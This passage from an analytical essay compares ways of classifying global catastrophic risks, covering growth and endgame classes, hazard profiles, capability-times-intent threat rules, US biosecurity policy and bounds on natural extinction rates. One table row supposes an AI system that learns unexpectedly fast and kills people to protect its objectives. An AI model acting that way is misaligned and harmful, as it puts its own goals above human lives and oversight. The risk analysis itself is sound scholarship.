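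Some cascades are harder to stop than others. A pathogen with a long incubation period can spread far before anyone notices it, and a failure in a fast automated system might be over before anyone could act. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that what counts as fast depends on technology and institutions. A risk's class can therefore change even if the danger itself stays the same. Good laboratories might let doctors catch an outbreak while it was small. Without them, the disease might be everywhere before anyone recognised it, and "large" would be the better description.

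To cause extinction, a global catastrophe must also reach the last survivors or prevent them from recovering. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this stage the endgame and divide it into five classes:

- *Ubiquity risk*: the danger is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be, like a deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere.
- *Vector risk*: people carry the danger with them, as they would a virus. It must still get to submarine crews and isolated peoples.
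- *Agency risk*: a deliberate actor, human or not, tries to reach everybody.
- *Habitat risk*: the environment can no longer easily support human life, for instance because crops fail for many years.
- *Capability risk*: society permanently loses an important ability and eventually dies out as a result, perhaps after hundreds or thousands of years.

In the term "capability risk", capability means something that society used to be able to do, such as adapt to new circumstances, rather than the usual sense of what a threat could do. An engineered virus may be very capable in the usual sense without being a capability risk, because it could kill people directly.

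Cotton-Barratt and colleagues combine these classes with their classes of origin in five examples:

| Example | Origin | Growth | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
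| A conventional war becomes nuclear, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to protect its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars escalate in the same way but end differently. In the war that begins with a false alarm, humanity dies out in the nuclear winter. In the other, which is started on purpose, civilisation never recovers. Some people survive, but they have lost the technology they would need to avoid a later disaster, and that disaster kills them. These endings don't depend on how the wars began, so either war could have ended like the other.

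Some of the entries are tentative. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the AI system under leverage because they assume that a single improvement in an algorithm triggers its rapid learning, but they say the risk might instead be a rapid cascade. They also say the line between habitat and capability risks is rough. Habitat risks damage the world around people, while capability risks damage society, or even people's biology or psychology.

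### Weaknesses in the society that is hit

All five examples begin with something dramatic. In the chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published as a paper in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas say they think researchers have focused too much on single events that lead directly to extinction. Several slower, duller problems could combine to cause it too, and this may be more likely. They also complain that Bostrom's grid does little to distinguish one existential risk from another, since it sorts them only by scope and intensity.

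Liu and colleagues write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure here means the contact between a hazard and a vulnerability. The formula is hard to use for calculation because the three factors have no agreed units. It does show that there is no risk if any factor is zero, and that a modest hazard can be disastrous if the other two factors are large.

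Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four kinds. *Ontological* ones come with being human, or with humanity's position in space and time. *Passive* ones exist because people failed to act, *active* ones because people did too little or did the wrong thing, and *intentional* ones because someone created them on purpose. For example, the need to eat would be an ontological vulnerability, and the lack of a grain reserve would be passive if nobody had ever tried to build one.

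This approach helps find dangers that a list of hazards would miss. Liu and colleagues mention AI surveillance tools that could help catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same tools might reveal the location of nuclear weapons that a country had thought secure, making nuclear deterrence less stable. The surveillance would leave the world more vulnerable to a catastrophe without being one itself. But almost any social problem could count as a vulnerability, and the four kinds don't show which matter most.

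### Classes built on measured properties

Two older schemes describe hazards by properties that can be measured or at least rated. In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) evaluated technologies using numerical physical, biological and social descriptors. They called the resulting profile of each hazard its "hazardousness".

*Managing Technological Hazards*, a chapter by a member of the same research group, lists five marks of an extremely hazardous technology that come from this work:

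- people designed it to kill living things, as with chemical pesticides
- it does harm only after a delay and stays potent for a long time, like asbestos
- it can cause catastrophic accidents, like jumbo jets
- it does harm persistently and almost everywhere, like motor vehicles
- it can cause damage of global extent that nobody has yet quantified, like acid rain

A profile preserves differences that a single number, such as yearly deaths, would hide. Car accidents are frequent and kill a few people at a time, while a jumbo jet crash can kill hundreds at once. On this scale, even an accident of that size could count as "catastrophic". But a profile requires data, and while cars and aircraft have long accident records, most of the entries for nuclear winter would be guesses.

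Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, used eight criteria: the amount of damage, its probability, the remaining uncertainty, geographical spread, persistence, irreversibility, delay, and the potential to cause public protest. Even if each criterion could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn kept six classes, on the grounds that some criteria are closely linked and many combinations have few or no real examples. The names come from Greek mythology:

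| Class | Probability | Damage | Other feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | None | Nuclear power plants, dams, meteorite impacts |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, nuclear early-warning systems |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | Sudden climate shifts, some genetic engineering |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Persistent damage | Long-lived organic pollutants |
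| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Human-caused climate change, loss of biodiversity |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Public alarm | Electromagnetic fields |

The classes mix natural and human sources, such as meteorites and nuclear power plants. Climate change appears twice because scientists know much less about sudden shifts than about gradual warming. Klinke and Renn recommend scientific risk management for Damocles and Cyclops, precaution for Pythia and Pandora, and public discussion for Cassandra and Medusa. Their *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* also applies the classes to systemic risks, whose harm spreads well beyond the area it first affects.

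The six classes depend on what people know and feel about a risk at least as much as on its effects. An earthquake is in the Cyclops class because nobody can say how likely it is. If seismologists learned to estimate its probability and found it low, it would move to the Damocles class, even though its effects would be the same.

### Can a classification leave the source out?

A purely effect-based scheme would put two catastrophes in the same class if they differed only in what started them.

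Classifying by death toll passes this test, and so does classifying by the systems and spread mechanisms that Avin and colleagues describe. Bostrom's four classes also pass, though his wording nearly fails. He defines a bang as the result of an accident or a deliberate act, which doesn't separate risks by source as long as "accident" covers asteroids and natural diseases. Within the class, however, he lists deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology separately, even though both could release the same self-replicating machines.

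The third part of Avin and colleagues' scheme fails to keep the source of a risk out of the classification. They treat a natural pandemic as one scenario until they consider how prevention might have failed. They then clearly distinguish a pandemic that follows underinvestment in veterinary surveillance from one that follows a laboratory accident, even though the virus could be identical in both. This is hard to avoid, because people often prevent a catastrophe by acting on whatever would start it. Avin and colleagues also place six ways of reducing risk on a grid. Deflecting asteroids, dismantling nuclear weapons and restricting risky technologies all address particular sources. Producing food without sunlight, limiting human contact during a pandemic and making digital systems more resilient can help whoever or whatever caused the catastrophe.

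Liu and colleagues focus on weaknesses rather than hazards, and sort them by source. Suppose two countries have the same gap in their power grids, one through neglect and the other through sabotage. They would call the first gap a passive vulnerability and the second an intentional one, although the same storm would black out both countries.

The scheme of Hohenemser and colleagues also includes intentionality as a descriptor. A chemical designed to kill insects could therefore have a different profile from an equally poisonous one designed to remove paint. This idea of intent is much broader than the one used to define terrorism, since the makers of the insecticide need not want to hurt people. Hohenemser and colleagues also selected their hazards by source before measuring anything, since they studied only technological hazards.

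In Klinke and Renn's scheme, the source of a risk can affect its class by affecting its probability. They put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the Cyclops class because human behaviour makes the chance of harm uncertain. If analysts could estimate how often a virus would jump from animals but not how often terrorists would release it, the same virus would belong to two classes. This can happen in any scheme that includes probability, because probability depends on how an event starts as well as on what it does.

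Cotton-Barratt and colleagues arrive at agency risk, a less obvious class, by elimination. A danger that isn't everywhere, and that people don't carry with them, would be extremely unlikely to reach every last person unless someone was trying to make it do so. Such an actor could also anticipate where survivors would hide. This intent to reach everyone is separate from the intent that started the catastrophe, which doesn't affect the classification. Terrorists who release a virus want to do harm, but theirs is a vector risk because the virus can reach the last survivors without their help. Agency risk also includes cases where someone tries to reach everybody and kills them only by accident.

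The class might be definable without mentioning deliberate actors. A danger would belong to it if it searched for survivors and changed course when they moved or hid. Only behaviour would count, so nobody would have to settle whether an AI system really intends anything. The definition needs the word "searched" to exclude dangers such as a virus that evolves to evade vaccines, which also responds to what people do but which a sealed shelter would still keep out.

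With that change, and without the categories for failures of prevention, the classes of growth and endgame could be based purely on effects, but they would still be hard to use without knowing the source. A forecaster can't observe whether a future danger will search for survivors, so they have to infer it from what the danger is. An army, unlike a dust cloud, can search for people. Even the forecast for a familiar virus may depend on its source, because attackers who released it in several cities at once would leave doctors less time to respond.

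## Classifying by capability

Scientists can estimate the capability of a large asteroid in a harmless orbit, just as they can for the virus in the locked freezer. The asteroid's mass and speed give a fair idea of how much energy an impact would release. Something can have a capability without ever exercising it, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

Classifying by capability therefore puts threats that will probably never hurt anyone in the same class as threats that will.

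"Capability" can describe either a dangerous thing or whoever holds it. A terrorist group without access to a dangerous virus has little capability. If the group steals a sample, its capability increases greatly, even though the virus hasn't changed.

### Capability multiplied by intent

Analysts who assess military threats often multiply capability by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, recalls that people in the defence sector widely accepted this rule when she worked there as an analyst. She traces it to a 1958 paper in which the political scientist J. David Singer discussed disarmament during the Cold War. Singer's version was about how threatening an actor looks to someone else:

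Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Observers have to estimate both factors, so they can be wrong about either. Because the rule multiplies them, the perceived threat is zero if either factor is zero. A state could therefore reassure a rival by giving up its weapons or by convincing the rival that it would never use them.

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1:

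| Case | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state with a large arsenal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Friendly state with an equal arsenal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Small sect that wants to end the world | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Large asteroid | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The two states are equally capable, but the hostile one looks eight times as threatening. The friendly state's score would rise to 0.72 if a coup brought an equally hostile government to power there, even with no new weapons. Classifying by capability alone would put both states and the asteroid in one class. Singer's rule separates them by adding intent, which is part of a threat's source, so it combines the two ways of classifying.

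The friendly state and the sect have the same score. But a sensible government would watch the sect in case it acquired a weapon, while with the friendly state it would mostly want good relations and precautions against accidents. The single number doesn't show this difference, and it looks more exact than it is because intent has no unit of measurement.

The asteroid's score of zero is wrong as a measure of danger. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Oren 2025) opens with Japan's March 2011 earthquake, after which the prime minister, Naoto Kan, slept in his office for a week. Kan clearly perceived a threat, although nobody had intended the earthquake. Accidents cause the same problem, since a friendly state that launched a missile by mistake would have meant no harm.

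One solution is to use the rule only for deliberate harm, as the Cabinet Office does with the word "threat". Another is to replace intent with the probability that the threat will be realised. Astronomers could calculate this probability for an asteroid from its orbit. For a hostile state, it would depend on intent, deterrence, opportunity and the reliability of the state's equipment, so an analyst would still need to know what its leaders wanted. This version covers every hazard, but it is just the usual calculation of risk as likelihood multiplied by damage.

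### Planning without a named enemy

In the 1990s the US military planned largely around possible wars with Iraq and North Korea. Planners call a single imagined war like these a point scenario. It specifies the enemy, the place, and details such as how much warning there will be. A force that does well in one scenario might do badly if the warning came a week later or the enemy were a different country.

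*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (Davis, 2002) described a different way for the Department of Defense to analyse its needs. Davis worked at RAND, a research organisation that advises the department. He defined capabilities-based planning as providing capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within an economic framework that forces planners to choose. For example, planners might ask whether their forces could fight far from home against an enemy with many missiles. They would vary the distance, warning time and number of missiles, then look for an affordable force that did reasonably well in most cases.

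"Capability" here means what the planners' own forces can do. To decide what those forces need, planners have to consider what an enemy could do, but they can do this without deciding who the enemy is.

Planning by capability suited the period after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States could not name its next adversary. The 2001 defence review put more weight on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be. Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) reported that the Department of Defense had adopted planning based on capabilities rather than on specific scenarios or threats. Planners could work towards one of the review's goals, projecting and sustaining forces in distant areas despite an enemy's efforts to keep them out, without knowing who that enemy would be.

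Critics have complained that the idea is vague, and the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) acknowledges that people interpret it differently. A more serious complaint is that planners can't say how much capability is enough without an enemy to measure against. Almost any weapon would be useful against some imaginable enemy, so a service that wants an expensive aircraft can always describe a capability that requires it.

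Davis's definition offers a partial answer because it includes a limited budget, which forces planners to choose. But planners can't tell from a budget which capabilities to fund. They also need some idea of which adversaries are likely, so they have to consider the source again when they set priorities.

The National Academies thought the main weakness of the earlier planning was its reliance on single scenarios, more than its use of threats, and that planners should still consider a range of specific possibilities. This seems right, and it makes the case for capabilities-based planning more modest. Planners have good reason to prepare for many possible enemies, but not to ignore who those enemies are. By 2018 the US defence strategy again named China and Russia as the country's main rivals, and it makes sense for planners who can name a likely adversary to study its forces in particular.

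### Named agents and dangerous functions

Biosecurity officials can control a list of named viruses, bacteria and toxins, or they can control anything able to do certain kinds of harm. A list is easy to use because laboratory staff can look up a name, and a court can decide whether they had permission to hold the agent. The US Federal Select Agent Program uses a list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no single, overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those in this program, which covers only certain agents and toxins.

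A list of dangerous agents may leave some out. In *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018) tried instead to identify the attributes of the microorganisms most likely to cause a global biological catastrophe. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary, *Study by Center for Health Security identifies characteristics of microorganisms* (2018), preparedness work has relied mainly on a historical list based on biological warfare agents, political considerations and recent outbreaks. This list fails to account for the most serious agents that are still unknown or have no historical precedent. For example, a new animal virus would not be on any list when it first infected a person.

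Officials often list an agent because of what it could do, so its name stands in for a capability. But Adalja and colleagues' history of the lists suggests that officials have had other reasons too. An agent listed because of politics or an old weapons programme may receive attention that a more dangerous agent needs.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) announces a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any biological agent, listed or not, if the research meets a test of capability and a test of effects. The research must make the agent more dangerous, and it must be capable of seriously harming society, for example by causing a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

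Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new approach as centred on the potential consequences of research. This is also accurate, and it shows how easily the two tests merge, since reviewers can hardly judge what an agent could do without imagining what would happen if it escaped.

The policy also classifies by source. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless one of these is involved, so whether it prohibits a calculation can depend on who performs it. Officials must also list these countries, institutions and individuals, though the government no longer relies on a list of pathogens to classify research.

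Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of the change because no number of lists can cover everything that life sciences research might produce. But the change also requires a lot of extra judgment. According to Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, not just projects they already consider risky. They must also distinguish a "substantial risk" of a prohibited result from a mere potential for one, because research with only the potential may still receive funding after an independent review. Two reviewers could easily disagree about that distinction, in which case Howard and Longstaff would say that the categories were not repeatable.

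Infectious disease experts warned that the ban could weaken preparation for future outbreaks by limiting carefully regulated research, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The government had scheduled the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews.

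The July policy leaves the Select Agent Program in place, and other recent measures combine lists with tests of function. Earlier guidance for synthetic DNA companies from ASPR, the preparedness office in the US health department, defined sequences of concern as those that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they come from unregulated agents. On 5 November the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a federal standards institute will maintain a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern. Suppliers must also check who their customers are. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover buyers without federal funding.

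The US Treasury proposed a similar combination in October for certain dealings with foreign companies and individuals. The rule would cover work on some export-controlled agents and on novel agents "capable of similar effects", according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026).

| US measure | What officials consider | Who must comply |
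|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Names on a list | Holders of listed agents |
| Research policy, July 2026 | What the research could produce, its possible consequences and who does it | Federal agencies and the researchers and institutions they fund |
| Treasury proposal, October 2026 | A list, plus new agents with similar effects | Americans in certain dealings with foreign companies and individuals |
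| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | A list, an algorithm and the customer's identity | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers |

A list with a clause for similar agents seems like a sensible compromise. Most people can still look up names, and reviewers need to use judgment only for unlisted agents, though people could still disagree about what counts as similar.

### The argument from measurability

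Many people prefer to classify by capability because they think observers can measure it, whereas intent is hidden and can change quickly. Some AI developers reason similarly when they require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The argument holds only if intent is harder to measure than capability and changes faster, and if a good classification should rest on whatever people can measure best.

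Intent is hard to judge. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo suggests that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. She sees the same difficulty in relations between the United States and China, whose governments distrust each other's long-term aims. But her British example also counts against leaving intent out, because Germany's intentions were among the things British leaders most needed to know.

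Capability can be hard to judge too. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American analysts correctly judged that it intended to attack, but they misjudged the armies' capability and expected Kyiv to fall within days. They could count the troops and weapons on the border, but the totals were a poor guide to how well either army would fight.

Scientists can measure some properties of a virus in a laboratory, but they can't directly test whether it would cause a pandemic, because the test might start one. The July policy therefore relies on expert opinion. It treats research as having the "potential" for a prohibited result if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect that result with a non-trivial likelihood. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires an estimate, as judging intent does.

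Intent does not always change faster than capability, even though it usually takes years to build a large arsenal and only days to replace a government. France has been able to do terrible damage to Britain with nuclear weapons for decades without wanting to, so its intent has been at least as stable as its arsenal. Capability can also change quickly. A small group can acquire a weapon in a day by stealing it, and instructions can spread as fast as people can copy a file. An adversary may switch to a capability that nobody is watching.

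A better reason to start with capability, even if it is hard to measure, is that nothing can cause a catastrophe without the capability to do so, but many things could cause one without intent. If inspectors are sure that a laboratory holds nothing dangerous, they can rule out both a deliberate release and an accidental leak. If they are sure only that the staff mean well, they still can't rule out a leak. Capability is therefore a good first test of which laboratories need attention, although it doesn't show what kind they need.

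### False alarms, worst cases and slow harms

Suppose 1,000 laboratories could handle a dangerous virus, and someone at one of them would misuse it. A capability test would flag all 1,000. Whether this is a problem depends on how the authorities respond. They could reasonably inspect the locks and air filters at every laboratory, because any of them could have an accident. But treating every employee as a suspect would waste police time and make honest scientists less willing to cooperate.

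False alarms between states can be more dangerous. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses how the steps a state takes to protect itself can make other states less secure. Suppose a peaceful state buys missiles because it fears its neighbour. If the neighbour looks only at capability, it will see a new threat and buy missiles of its own, which will seem to confirm the first state's fears.

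A finer classification of capabilities could prevent some of these alarms. Jervis considers whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds them gives its neighbours little reason to worry. But many weapons are useful for both defence and attack, and neighbours still have to judge the intent of a state that builds those.

Ignoring intent also encourages people to reason from the worst case. In terms of Singer's rule, it amounts to giving every actor the highest score for intent and then ranking them by the most damage they could do. This produces an upper limit on the danger, which engineers might want when they design a shelter. It is a poor basis for dividing a budget, because many threats have equally bad worst cases but very different likelihoods. The July policy partly guards against this by excluding from its definition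 of potential any experiment whose dangerous outcome experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The exclusion makes sense, but it means that reviewers are judging probability as well as capability.

Slow harms are harder to classify by capability. No motorist or power station could cause catastrophic climate change alone, and hardly anybody intends it. Checking each emitter for the capability to cause a global catastrophe would therefore miss the danger from their combined emissions. Singer's rule would miss it too, because it would score each emitter's threat as zero for lack of intent. The dull catastrophes described by Liu and colleagues, in which several modest problems combine, could be missed in the same way.

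One reply is to treat all emitters as a single agent with an enormous combined capability, but there is no such agent for officials to inspect, license or deter. Another is to assign the capability to the greenhouse gases already in the air and measure it by the warming they cause. That can be useful but classifies climate change by its effects. Capability is a more natural basis for classifying something that one owner can lock away or destroy, such as a stored virus or a warhead.

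## Arguments for putting source first

Planners can record both the source and the effects of every risk, but they usually have to put one first, because the main category determines which office handles a risk and which other risks compete with it for money. People who put source first can base their case on how catastrophes are prevented, how likely they are, or whether a danger reacts to defences.

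### Prevention

The argument from prevention begins with cases like the virus that could reach people in four ways:

1. Stopping a catastrophe from starting is often the best way to reduce the risk.
2. The measures that would stop it depend on its source, even if the effects would be identical.
3. A classification should separate risks that call for different measures.
4. So a classification should separate risks by source.

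Premise 2 is the main one, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' remark about natural and engineered pandemics supports it. Testing farm animals could catch a new virus before it infected many people, but it wouldn't prevent a laboratory leak. Insurance could give laboratories a financial reason to be careful, because careless ones would pay higher premiums, but it wouldn't deter terrorists, who don't buy it.

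Sorting by source also groups risks whose effects look unrelated. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that restricting access to dangerous information may prevent many attacks by malicious groups, whichever system the attackers target. An official who sorted only by effect might file a plot to spread a human disease under health and a plot to spread a crop disease under food, and miss that one measure could stop both.

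The premise is weaker for natural risks. A telescope that finds asteroids is useless against an animal virus, and the two hazards have little in common except that scientists need to study them before anyone can prevent them. An official who knows only that a risk is a possible accident can at least start with safety rules and fail-safe design, but knowing only that a risk is natural isn't enough to choose a measure. Some measures also work against several sources, such as a better lock on the freezer, which would keep out both a thief and a careless visitor.

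A critic can accept these arguments and still object that labelling a risk by its source is useful only before the event, since patients need the same treatment whatever the source. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in prevention, response and resilience, and the source of a risk mainly guides prevention.

Governments build hospitals and stockpile food before a catastrophe, and its source hardly matters for either. So even if a label has to be useful before the event, when governments do their planning, that is only a limited reason to put source first.

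A better reply is that the source may still be active after the catastrophe has begun. Terrorists who released a virus in one city may have more of it, so the police have to find them while doctors treat the sick. Infected animals may keep passing the virus to people until someone closes the market where they are sold. Other responders therefore need to know the source even though the doctors don't. This reply doesn't apply to an asteroid impact, because the same asteroid can't hit again.

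The argument gives a good reason to divide a prevention budget by source, but it would justify putting source first in the whole classification only if prevention deserved most of the money. That is plausible for a large asteroid, but less so for an outbreak that doctors could contain.

### Probability and the record of survival

Source might also come first because it indicates how likely a catastrophe is:

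1. Humans have lived with natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, and would probably have died out if those hazards were very likely to kill everyone.
2. Natural hazards are no more dangerous to humanity now than they were in the past.
3. No long record limits the danger from new human-made hazards, and some of them look much more dangerous.
4. So natural risks deserve lower priority, and a classification should keep them apart from human-made ones.

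Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantify the first premise in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume that humanity's extinction rate from natural hazards, *m*, is the same every year. Fossil studies suggest that a constant rate is a good approximation for many kinds of species.

If *m* is small, the chance of surviving one year is about 1 − *m*. To survive *T* years, humanity has to do this *T* times in a row, so the chance is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *T* times. For small *m* this is almost exactly:

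Chance of surviving *T* years = exp(−*mT*)

Nobody knows *m*, but fossils give a *T* of 200,000 years, so we can calculate how high *m* could be before humanity's survival became very surprising. If survival had a 1 in 10 chance, then exp(−*mT*) = 0.1, so *mT* is about 2.3 and the annual rate is about 1 in 87,000. If survival had only a one-in-a-million chance, *mT* would be about 13.8 and the annual rate about 1 in 14,000.

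Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider longer records, which give lower limits. The formula gives these results, to two significant figures:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate if survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Annual rate if survival had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
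| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

At the rate in the third column, humanity would have had a 10 per cent chance of lasting as long as it has. This does not mean that there is a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is higher. Working out that probability also requires a judgement about how plausible each rate was before looking at the record.

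The figures are upper limits, so the real rate could be far lower. They also cover undiscovered natural hazards, which a list of asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars would omit. If the rate has varied, the calculation limits only its average over the whole period, and today's rate could be higher.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human values. By these estimates, engineered pandemics are more than 300 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as all natural risks together, and unaligned AI is 1,000 times as likely.

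The estimate for nature fits the survival record. An annual rate of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's figure. (His definition of existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that some people survive, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

The other two numbers are Ord's judgments, and no record of the same kind supports them. *Extinction of the human species* says that robust likelihoods are not possible for engineered pandemics. It contrasts Ord's 1 in 30 with the view of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that an engineered agent is extremely unlikely to cause full extinction, though they don't rule it out. Snyder-Beattie, the lead author of the paper on natural extinction, agrees with Ord about natural risk but disagrees widely with him about risk from technology.

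Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to support the third premise with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate in the table. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is a supposition, and 1962 may have been the most dangerous year of the nuclear age, so one can't assume that every year carries the same risk.

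*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses recorded close calls to estimate that civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert face an annual hazard of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. It describes this as far above the natural rate of extinction, but notes that too few years have passed since the Cold War to say much about the current risk. The comparison with natural extinction is not quite right, because a civilisation can end without everyone dying.

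The survival formula doesn't settle the matter either. The record of nuclear weapons is too short to rule out a high risk, but that isn't evidence that the risk is high.

### Could the record be a product of luck?

People can study the record only because humanity survived. If a thousand species like ours had evolved and natural disasters had wiped out all but one, scientists from the surviving species would still look back on a long, unbroken history. They might conclude that the universe was safe when they had just been lucky.

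Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this objection by adding a second event to their model. After a species appears, it has to develop the ability to study its own past, and only species that do so before they die out can ask the question. They try four versions of this event, in which it happens by chance at a constant rate, by chance at a rising rate, after several smaller steps, or after a fixed length of time.

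In the constant-rate version, the bias is small. Even if the ability to do science normally took an extremely long time to develop, the 1 in 87,000 limit would rise only to about 1 in 50,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000.

Suppose natural disasters usually wiped out a species within 1,000 years, while science usually took a million years to develop. The few species that developed science before dying out would nearly all have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a short history. A species that looks back on 200,000 years is therefore probably not living in such a dangerous world.

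The reasoning fails if science can't come early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was, and we could learn nothing from the record. The rising-rate and several-step versions have the same problem if they make early science almost impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because most biological and cultural changes depend partly on chance. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is decent evidence that the timing of such changes can vary a lot, but it isn't direct evidence about science, which might still have needed a long minimum period in every human group.

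They also compare their limits with evidence that depends much less on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even by a generous count, there have been only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both findings would be surprising if the natural extinction rate were as high as 1 in 10,000 per year. The survivorship objection seems to weaken the limits only slightly.

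### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A more serious problem is that the record concerns extinction, whereas most catastrophes that governments worry about would leave survivors. One estimate in the 2019 paper is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years. At that rate, humanity has lived through roughly a dozen, all before modern civilisation.

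In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) gives the collapse of civilisation a weight, *w*, equal to its long-term harm divided by the long-term harm from extinction. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild, *w* is close to 0 and a low natural extinction rate is nearly all that matters. But *w* is close to 1 if they would probably never recover, and the record of survival then leaves out most of the danger.

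To use invented figures, suppose natural hazards have a 1 in 100 chance of causing collapse this century, and *w* is 0.1. The expected long-term harm would equal that of a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, ten times Ord's figure for natural risk. Baum doesn't try to estimate *w*. He reports that Bostrom and Ord expect survivors to recover in most cases, while a more detailed study for which he was lead author reached a less optimistic conclusion.

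The volcanologists Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani argue that people underestimate large eruptions. According to the University of Cambridge, they use ice cores to estimate a 1 in 6 chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years, and call the lack of government investment "reckless". Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanic eruptions over a century at about 1 in 10,000. These estimates need not conflict, because the first is the chance of an eruption of a given size and the second is the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe.

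But the two figures describe different events. Cassidy and Mani give the chance that a large eruption will happen, and Ord gives the chance that an eruption will destroy humanity's long-term potential. If both are right, then at most about 1 in 1,700 magnitude 7 eruptions would end in existential catastrophe. That isn't absurd, since humanity recovered from the last eruption of this size, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which ruined harvests as far away as Europe and North America.

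Cassidy and Mani, in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, describe the 1 in 6 as the probability of an eruption with significant global impacts, not of extinction. They disagree with Ord mainly about how vulnerable the modern world is. In comments published by the University of Birmingham, Cassidy says that the world now has eight times the population and more than forty times the trade it had in 1815, and that its complex networks could make it more vulnerable to a major eruption. He may be right, but richer countries can also send food to places where the harvest has failed, which was much harder then.

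Other natural catastrophes that fall short of extinction are also fairly frequent. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* gives average return periods of no more than a few hundred years for large eruptions, pandemics and geomagnetic storms. Ranking these as low priorities because they are natural would mean applying a figure for extinction to events that nobody expects to cause it.

The second premise is also doubtful, because natural hazards may have become more dangerous. Baum cites David Manheim's point that a deadly disease could have wiped out one isolated group of early humans without reaching the others or leaving any trace for archaeologists. Air travel could now spread the same disease between populations. Humanity's past may therefore include many outbreaks that would be catastrophic today.

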